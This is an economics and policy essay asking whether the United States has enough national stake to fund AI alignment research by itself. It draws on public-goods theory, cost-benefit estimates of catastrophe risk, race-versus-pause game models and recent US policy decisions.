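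Published alignment research fits the theory better than free trade does, because a country can use tariffs to restrict foreigners' access to its market but can't use them to keep foreign engineers from reading a paper. But the United States could turn the research into a club good by sharing it only with its allies. It could classify work done in government laboratories or make secrecy a condition of its grants. Research that companies pay for themselves would be harder to control. American export rules generally do not cover research that is already public, so the government would have to step in before publication.

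Such a club would give Washington a more believable threat than refusing to do the research. In the worked example, the country with a 40% share could do its $16 billion of research and shut out an ally with a 20% share. The ally could then buy $4 billion of its own research and end up $4 billion ahead. As a member, it would receive $16 billion in benefits, so it would gain by joining at any fee below $12 billion. The larger country could charge a substantial fee and would keep its own benefits even if the ally said no.

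The calculation counts an outsider's benefit as zero, but foreigners would still be safer if American models behaved well. The more outsiders benefit, the less an ally would pay to join. Secrecy would also hurt the club, because fewer researchers could check its findings and outside developers might release systems that the findings would have made safer. The harm would probably be greatest if the club excluded China, because Chinese developers are the closest to the American frontier.

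A club could also worsen the rivalry between the great powers. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might contribute to AI safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and protect its technological lead. Such a power would be close to the coercive leader that Gilpin and Krasner describe. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting without coordination may also provoke further racing, which would undo part of the benefit of their contributions.

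### The means of pressure

Washington has at least three things that other governments want: chips, access to American models and access to the American market.

Chips are probably the United States' most powerful means of putting pressure on other countries. American companies design most of the processors used to train frontier models, and the US government has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. A small country that wants its own large data centre has few good alternatives. But most of these chips are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, so the United States also depends on other countries to apply this pressure.

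Cutting off access to models is a weaker threat. The leading American models run on servers that their developers or cloud companies control, so the US government could try to have those companies cut off customers in an uncooperative country. But the customers could switch to Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. They would get somewhat worse models, and American companies would lose revenue and perhaps never win those customers back.

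Market access affects far more of another country's economy, and the Trump administration has already used it to obtain promises about AI. In August 2025 the European Union agreed to a trade framework that capped American tariffs on most of its exports at 15%. In the same framework, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to match American rules against technology leaks.

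The administration has also used chips for bargaining. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Both deals show that Washington can attach conditions to AI technology, but those conditions concerned sales, security and revenue, and did not require anyone to pay for alignment research.

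A condition about research would also be hard to enforce. Officials can count chips or tariff payments, but a government told to spend $50 million on alignment could relabel an existing computer science budget. The United States would need its own experts to judge whether the work was any good.

### Willingness since 2025

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), of which it was the largest funder. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, Trump complained of "unfairly onerous payments" and said that China, with three times the US population, contributed nearly 90% less. He also gave non-financial reasons, blaming the WHO for its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and for giving in to political pressure from its members.

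In Olson's theory, China's small payments would not be a reason for the United States to leave the World Health Organization, because Americans gain as much from disease monitoring whether or not China pays its share. But Trump treated other countries' free-riding as a grievance, which a cost-benefit calculation leaves out. A president who felt the same way about alignment might refuse to fund research that was well worth its cost to Americans.

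The other members made up only part of the loss. In May 2025 they agreed to raise their fixed dues by 20%, but also approved a budget for 2026–27 about a fifth smaller than first proposed.

The aid cuts of 2025 are weaker evidence, because much foreign aid is not a public good. Grain given to one family cannot feed another. But the main American aid agency, USAID, also paid for work on infectious diseases that protected people well beyond the countries receiving it. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the government was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes, and in July the State Department took over what was left. Rubio had said that every dollar must make the United States safer, stronger or more prosperous. Alignment research could pass this test of national interest, but so could much of the disease work, and officials cancelled a lot of that within weeks.

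The United States took a different approach with NATO, in the clearest recent case of a leader coercing others into sharing a cost. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies pledged to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, up from the earlier target of 2%. Trump had demanded 5% and repeatedly suggested that the United States might not defend allies that paid too little. When Spain said it could meet its obligations by spending about 2.1%, he threatened to make it pay through trade.

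Olson and Zeckhauser doubted in 1966 that such a threat could work, because the United States would endanger itself by carrying it out. It may have worked better in 2025 because the allies could believe that Trump meant it. A leader who seems not to care much about a public good can more easily make others pay for it. But Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had also given the allies a reason to spend more, and European defence budgets were already rising. The summit therefore doesn't show how much of the increase American pressure caused.

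The pledge also let countries count spending that was only loosely military. Only 3.5 of the 5 percentage points are for core military spending. The rest can go to related items such as infrastructure, and Italian politicians soon suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily. It would be even easier for countries to relabel other spending as alignment research. Threats would also be less effective at getting them to fund it, because a country keeps the tanks it buys, but everyone can use the research it pays to publish.

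The United States' conduct at AI summits suggests that it objects more to international commitments than to research. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined a non-binding declaration, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the US government totally rejected global governance of AI.

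Signing a declaration requires almost no spending, and a government that refuses to sign one can still pay for research. In July 2025, between the two summits, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that recommended government investment in understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan said that nobody could fully predict how the most advanced models would behave, which made them hard to use in defence and national security. The United States would have this reason to fund alignment research even if no other country paid for any, but it is also a reason to keep some of the results secret.

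## The case that a large national stake does not become public money

A sceptic can accept that Americans have more to gain from alignment research than anyone else and still doubt that Congress will pay for it. Companies may already be doing the work, officials may not believe in the danger, the results may help China, and safety work may slow AI development.

### When companies and donors already pay

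A government can free-ride on its own residents as well as on foreigners. If OpenAI or a charitable donor pays for an alignment method and publishes it, Americans get the benefit at no cost to the Treasury.

The companies have money to spend. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Those figures don't show how much went to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a share of 5% for a frontier laboratory. If that share applied to Anthropic's total computing spending, the company spent nearly $450 million on computing for safety research in those six months.

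*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2009) presents a model in which, if donors and the government care only about total funding, the government withdraws a dollar for each extra dollar that donors give. Heutel then looked for this effect in the tax returns of almost 30,000 charities over six years. His estimates suggested that donations reduced government grants, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

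The effect is clearer in higher education. Sav (2012), in *Government free riding in the public provision of higher education*, studied more than 1,000 American public colleges and universities and found that each dollar of private giving displaced 83 cents of state funding. Sav compared this with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s, so the size of the effect varies a lot. Congress may find it even easier to leave alignment to others, because it can decline to start a budget instead of having to cut an existing one.

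However, companies would probably stop paying long before the United States had as much research as it wanted. In the earlier example, a country with 40% of the benefit wants $16 billion of research, while a company that captured 5% would stop at $250 million. Four such companies would also stop at a total of $250 million, because each would count what the others had spent. The government would still want almost $16 billion more.

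The companies might respond by cutting their own $250 million, but Heutel's strongest finding was that government grants attracted private donations. This fits his theory that donors take a grant as a sign that a charity is worth supporting.

Companies are also likely to neglect research on preventing rare catastrophes. They have a commercial reason to make their products reliable, but Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they have no such reason to prevent these catastrophes, especially ones that would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers.

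Trout expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory research. Companies have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. But some researchers think much more capable systems will need an entirely new design, perhaps one that engineers can mathematically prove is safe. A company that looked for such a design would pay for every failed attempt, while its competitors could copy the one that worked. Trout therefore calls public grants essential, although his main proposal is compulsory insurance and he works for a company that insures AI risks.

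A company can lose money on safety even when nobody copies its research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full value of a safer model. The paper is about toxic output, misuse and misinformation, but the same problem could arise with alignment.

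The evidence that companies underspend on safety is mostly indirect. Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were still lacking in January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority, but experts in most fields would probably like more research. OpenAI's record is stronger evidence. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured, spread over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

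Companies could solve part of the problem themselves by pooling their safety research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. But they may not be willing to go first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's filing for a stock market listing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, though a company has obvious reasons to do that in a document for investors.

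### Whether officials believe in the risk

Economists can estimate a country's stake in alignment, but officials act on what they believe the stake to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about decisions to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically useful thinking. It adds that a governing party also wants to win the next election, which favours short-term policies. A president has to find the money for alignment research now, but if the research works, the benefit may be an accident prevented ten years later, which voters won't notice.

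Officials may not expect much blame for an accident either. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, contrasts AI with cars. A federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, so people can hold it responsible if the standards are too weak. The government has largely trusted the AI industry to regulate itself, so after a disaster officials could blame the company that built the system.

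The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, does not appear to have been a high priority. América TeVé reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and even OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it.

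PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed in November that officials at the centre now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope that a closer connection to the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Trump has also ordered a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, so he has not dismissed the subject altogether.

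The US government has often paid for research with distant and uncertain returns, particularly in defence. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Eisenhower administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency to fund ambitious military research. In the 1960s the agency began paying for an experimental computer network, ARPANET, decades before most people had heard of the internet. In 2017 the agency, now called DARPA, started a programme to develop AI systems that could explain their decisions. Its managers could fund this work without persuading voters that it would produce results before the next election.

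But the satellite had frightened Americans, and they knew who had launched it. Defence research also has a large established budget and powerful supporters in Congress. These examples show only that officials who believe in a threat will fund research long before it produces results. Alignment research would probably have a better chance as part of the defence budget, where officials could present it as a way to make American weapons and intelligence systems reliable.

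Beliefs in Washington can also change quickly. Roussel and colleagues describe how, within months of researchers' warnings in 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and the United States created a safety institute. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although Americans' stake in alignment had not changed.

### Research that helps a rival

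A method that makes AI follow instructions will also work for a hostile army. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that people can't carry out deliberate plans with an AI system that doesn't reliably pursue their goals. Alignment removes this obstacle for everyone, including would-be dictators. They mainly discuss future systems that could do any intellectual work better than people, but think current systems might present a milder version of the problem. In their view, many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though other techniques could in principle avoid this.

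Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that also makes AI more capable. They identify four risks for a country that works on AI safety with a rival:

- The work could make the most advanced AI systems anywhere more capable.
- It could help the rival more than the country itself.
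- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then considered how serious these risks were in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware, or a rival builds in a way to cheat | Less risky |
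| Protocols | Common standards for reporting AI accidents | A country pushes for standards that suit its own companies | Less risky |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety experiments | A rival uses the computers to build more capable or harmful systems | More risky |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test reveals secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More risky |

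Evaluations can help a rival even though they measure a model without changing it. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers have since built the instruction into some of their products, and a rival could do so just as easily.

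Bucknall and colleagues discuss cooperation, which is riskier than paying for research and publishing it. A foreign government can't plant a backdoor in an American laboratory's computers by reading its papers, but it could use a published method to improve its own AI. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a country might avoid some projects for this reason even when working alone. Their four areas also leave out most research on training models to behave well, where the overlap with capability may be greatest.

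Yet an accident with a rival's AI could hurt Americans too. Suppose a Chinese AI accident would cost Americans $500 billion, and publishing an alignment method would cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%. Publishing would then save Americans an expected $5 billion a year. The United States would still gain by publishing unless it expected the method, by making China's AI more usable, to do Americans more than $5 billion of harm each year.

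The United States made a similar choice during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent people from detonating nuclear weapons without authorisation. The locks gave Soviet leaders firmer control over weapons aimed at America, but also made accidental war less likely. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The same may not be true of an alignment method that is part of how a company trains its best models, though it is more likely to be true of a separate program that monitors a model for signs of trouble.

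So far, fear of China has not stopped American researchers from sharing their work. Since 2017 they have written more papers on AI safety with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country. Rivalry threatens publication more than funding, because if the US government became more worried, it could pay for research and keep the results secret.

### A stake in speed

If safety measures slowed frontier developers down, the United States would lose tax revenue, jobs and perhaps a military advantage, while a country without such developers would lose little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI and making it safe, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking similar precautions. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the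 United States ahead in AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Gan's model suggests that a laboratory can do more safety research without slowing development, even though both use the same chips. Gan imagines a laboratory that uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The extra safety research can use chips that would otherwise serve customers. In his main scenario, customers lose about two months' worth of service over 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

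These percentages come from Gan's assumptions about the risk and are not forecasts. He also found that slowing development can be cheaper when a laboratory uses most of its chips for research, as one company appears to do, based on its 2026 accounts. A government that cared only about speed would still prefer to take the chips from customers.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that a country might choose to stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution and can still win later, but a country that races is more likely to win. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

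A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control gives both countries a payoff of −C, so C = 5 means that losing control is five times as bad for each country as a safe win is good for the winner.

Each country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on σ, a measure of how uncertain the technology is. For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The country then has these expected payoffs:

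| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if they paused. When C is 5, a country wants to do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. When C is 10, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

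To find where these changes happen, let P be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A country will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For the two equal countries, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. They fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7, because losing is less of a disaster. They fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if σ is 0.2, because racing is less likely to decide who wins.

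A country with a large lead has less reason to race, since it will probably win anyway. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C reaches about 1. Its rival won't pause until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses while its rival tries to catch up, which an American president would be uncomfortable defending.

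Roussel and colleagues think that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Much of their evidence from governments dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

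The result depends heavily on how likely officials think a catastrophe is. If they put the risk from racing at 1% instead of 15%, but still expected racing to improve their chances of winning by the same amount, two equal countries would pause together only if C were at least 38, instead of 1.6. An official who doubts the danger can therefore accept the same model and decide to race.

But a government that has decided to race still has a reason to fund alignment research. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice to their model, in which a country keeps developing AI but works more on safety. They expect this choice to be best only in particular circumstances, because they assume that safety work slows a country down. Research that didn't slow it down would be more attractive. If C is 5 and both countries race, cutting the risk from 15% to 1% would raise each country's expected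 payoff from −0.33 to 0.45. The rival would gain as much as the country that paid for the research, but paying could still be worthwhile.

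## How large the American stake is compared with the cost

American agencies put a price on small risks of death. When the Department of Transportation considers a new safety rule, it estimates how many deaths the rule would prevent and multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life. That value is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, and in the United States it is about $10 million.

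Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk, such as the price of a bicycle helmet or the extra wages in a dangerous job. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists can use the same method to estimate what Americans should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe.

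### What a 1% risk is worth

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of losing it is worth $100,000. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to avoid that risk. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading that amount over the period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP to reduced economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

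The $100,000 is only worth paying if the money removes the risk, so Jones built a model in which it removes part of it. A typical American spends x a year on safety for about a decade. At the end, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Here y is income, u is the satisfaction from what is left to consume, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until the next dollar reduces satisfaction from consumption by as much as it raises the expected value of future life.

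Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)],

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. Jones sets α by assuming how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a whole year's GDP.

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
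| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the main case, the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them, and the best level averaged 8.1% across all of them. In 33%, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

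These results count only people already alive. When Jones also gave some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, the result in the main case rose to 29.5%.

However, the March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, far more than it could be worth.

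If the same equations include all ten years of cost, the best choice in the main case is to spend nothing, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best choice would probably be zero in most of the simulations too. Spending is worthwhile when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and at 5% the best choice is again about 8% of GDP a year. Jones repeated the 1% conclusion in the published chapter, but it seems to require a higher risk than the draft assumes.

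The model is also a poor guide to small budgets. The first billion dollars works about as well as the hundredth in the model, but the first grants in a neglected field might achieve much more than later ones. Spending several billion dollars on alignment research could therefore be worthwhile even if spending 1% of GDP on it would be wasteful.

### A case built from a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from things the US government could buy. Their list includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and argue that the benefit to Americans alone would be larger. Their cautious version of the calculation goes as follows:

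1. The measures cut the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe means one that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
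4. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays at once but gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits of that cut are more than 20 times the cost.

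They give foreign lives no weight in these calculations, although they consider those lives morally important. They also describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same 0.1 points. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a coalition of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-percentage-point figure by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds consistent with what we know. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They have no record of prevented catastrophes to check this claim against, although it sounds modest.

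Most of the money on the list would go to preventing pandemics, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. So their case for alignment research depends on whether $10 billion could reduce the risk that much, and we can't judge that from the overall total.

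### The break-even point

Olson's condition is that a member of a group gains by paying alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a country's own benefit is its population, times the value of a life, times the cut in risk. The research pays for itself if

cut in risk > cost ÷ (population × value of a life).

Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives a total of $3,400 trillion. A research programme costing $100 billion over ten years, or about $29 per American per year, would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points (about 1 in 34,000). Jones's 1% of GDP would come to roughly $3 trillion over the same period.

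With Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about the value of a life, the death toll and discounting, the break-even cut in risk is about 0.015 percentage points instead.

The same calculation works for other countries. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a discussion of Jones's work, reports that estimates of the value of a life in Europe are about half the American ones. The table uses $5 million per life for rich countries other than the United States and assumes $1 million for China.

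| Country or group | Population | Value of a life | Cut in risk that justifies $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $10 million | 0.003 points |
| European Union | 450 million | $5 million | 0.004 points |
| China | 1.4 billion | $1 million | 0.007 points |
| Mid-sized rich country | 60 million | $5 million | 0.033 points |
| Small rich country | 5 million | $5 million | 0.4 points |

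If $100 billion of research cut the risk by 0.01 points, the United States, the European Union and China would each gain by paying for all of it. If it cut the risk by 0.05 points, a country the size of Italy would too. The United States has the largest stake, but it may not be the only country that passes Olson's test, and each country that passes might wait for another to pay.

The American share of the world's benefit is about 4% if all lives count equally, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. It rises to about a quarter if each country values lives in proportion to its income, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output.

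### The probability of a catastrophe

To break even, a $100 billion programme has to remove only 0.3% of the risk if the risk is 1%, but about 30% of it if the risk is 0.01%. If the risk is below 0.003%, the programme can't break even, because even removing all of the risk would be worth less than the programme costs.

Published estimates are mostly far above those levels. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from AI at 10% over a century. He multiplied a 50% chance that AI matches human abilities in that time by a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Neither estimate covers the next decade specifically, and some of the outcomes they include would leave people alive but powerless.

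The survey has well-known problems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, AI researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in question wording. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that people tend to be overconfident and to misjudge small probabilities. He also quotes critics who think the survey was designed by people already worried about extinction.

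These are good reasons to distrust a figure of 5%, but they don't show that the true figure is below 0.01%. A sceptic who thinks the risk is 50 times smaller than the surveys' 5% would still put it at 0.1%. The programme would then have to remove 3% of the risk, which is demanding but not absurd.

Uncertainty could also lead a government either to spend more or to wait. Lashkari points out that a cautious government might plan for the worst plausible probability and spend more. But it will also learn more about the danger as AI develops, which gives it a reason to wait before committing large sums. Waiting is risky if alignment research takes years to produce anything useful.

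### A value meant for small risks

The $10 million figure is based on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people may not value larger risks at the same rate. Jones's $100,000 figure applies that rate to a risk 100 times larger, and few Americans could pay that much out of a year's income. This problem hardly affects the break-even calculation, because it reduces each person's risk by only 1 in 34,000, which is smaller than the risks economists usually study.

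It is harder to say whether human extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier and Lashkari both doubt that the public equates the two. Many people would say extinction is worse, because a road accident leaves the victim's family, town and country in place. But Chevalier notes that some philosophers don't think extinction is bad at all, and governments have not spent as if it were worse than the sum of the deaths.

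Chevalier tested this with asteroid defence. Congress told NASA in 2005 to track large nearby asteroids, but serious work on deflecting them began only in 2015. She estimates that an asteroid had a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it, and guesses that NASA's work has halved this. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 expected American lives for roughly $3 billion, or $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

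If Congress valued each life at $0.75 million when it considered AI, $100 billion of spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to break even, up from 0.003. The $0.75 million figure is rough because nobody knows whether NASA halved the asteroid danger, and it would be higher if NASA had achieved less. Public opposition can't easily explain the low spending on asteroids, since 60% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2023 that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

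Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may really see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may want more protection but struggle to judge such small probabilities, which limits the pressure on politicians. She also points out that a country can't keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. A government can give a vaccine to its own citizens first, and safer cars mostly protect its own drivers, but preventing extinction protects every other country's citizens too. Under Olson's theory, this shouldn't matter to a country that gains enough to pay alone, but voters may mind paying for everybody.

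The calculation also leaves out harms that don't kill anyone. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Some of these would follow from AI that worked exactly as its owners intended, so alignment research would not prevent them. But the research might prevent a disaster in which AI escaped human control and left people alive, which a calculation based only on deaths would not count.

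### How much risk the research would remove

The least certain input is how far research would reduce the risk. The main case in Jones's model, as described in his August 2025 slides, assumes that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At that rate, $100 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to break even. Shulman and Thornley's measures, which are mostly not about AI, would reduce it by about 0.025 points per $100 billion, or eight times what the programme needs to break even. Neither rate comes from data on alignment research, so it is unclear whether the research would break even.

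Money also changes how AI companies behave, which can undo some of its benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. The laboratory that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. As in Gan's other work, each laboratory initially devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

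In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. With the starting shares of safety and capability research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then raised the safety share at every laboratory and compared racing with a common speed limit, under which all three laboratories devote the same share to capability research.

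| Computing power for safety | Risk if laboratories race | Risk under a common limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Two things limit the benefit of the extra safety research. It has diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces knowledge only 1.6 times as fast. The laboratories also respond to the lower danger by racing harder. When safety gets 25% of their computing power, they put the other 75% into making AI more capable and leave none for serving customers.

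Public grants might work differently, because they could produce better methods instead of using more of the companies' chips. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research cut the risk from 75% to 44%. The risk would have fallen to about 32% if the laboratories hadn't sped up in response.

The common limit on speed is much more effective, but laboratories would use only 0.06% of their computing power to improve their models, and the 18-month race would take 69 months. If governments accepted a delay of at most 12 months, the risk would be 47% even with the best common limit, not much lower than the 53.6% with a 25% safety share and no limit.

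These percentages are scenario values, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other inputs to fit it. In a milder version that starts at 25%, the common limit reduces the risk to 3.8%. The model also leaves out what the public would lose when the limit delays AI's benefits.

Even so, the model is useful for comparing policies. A fall from 75% to 53.6% is thousands of times larger than the 0.003-point fall that would justify spending $100 billion, so an official who believed anything close to these numbers would fund the research. But the same official would also want to limit the speed of AI development. Lashkari similarly criticizes Jones for treating safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, even though many proposals for reducing the risk would also slow development.

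### What hosting the developers adds

The break-even sum includes only the value of survival, and any populous country has a stake in that. India has no frontier developers, but it would lose more lives than the United States in a catastrophe that killed everyone. If survival were all that mattered, the United States would be no more likely to pay than another country with as many people and similar incomes, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

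The United States also has a commercial stake because it hosts the developers. If alignment research makes AI agents reliable enough for banks and hospitals to use, American companies will sell more of them and the US government will collect more tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this added $15 billion a year to American incomes. Over ten years the gain would be $150 billion, more than the $100 billion cost of the programme, even if the risk of catastrophe were zero. Officials who don't believe in the danger could still support the research for this reason.

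But much of that money would go to the companies, which gives them a reason to pay for the research themselves. The gain would also shrink if foreign competitors used the same published methods to improve their own products and took customers from American companies, although their use of the research wouldn't make Americans any less safe.

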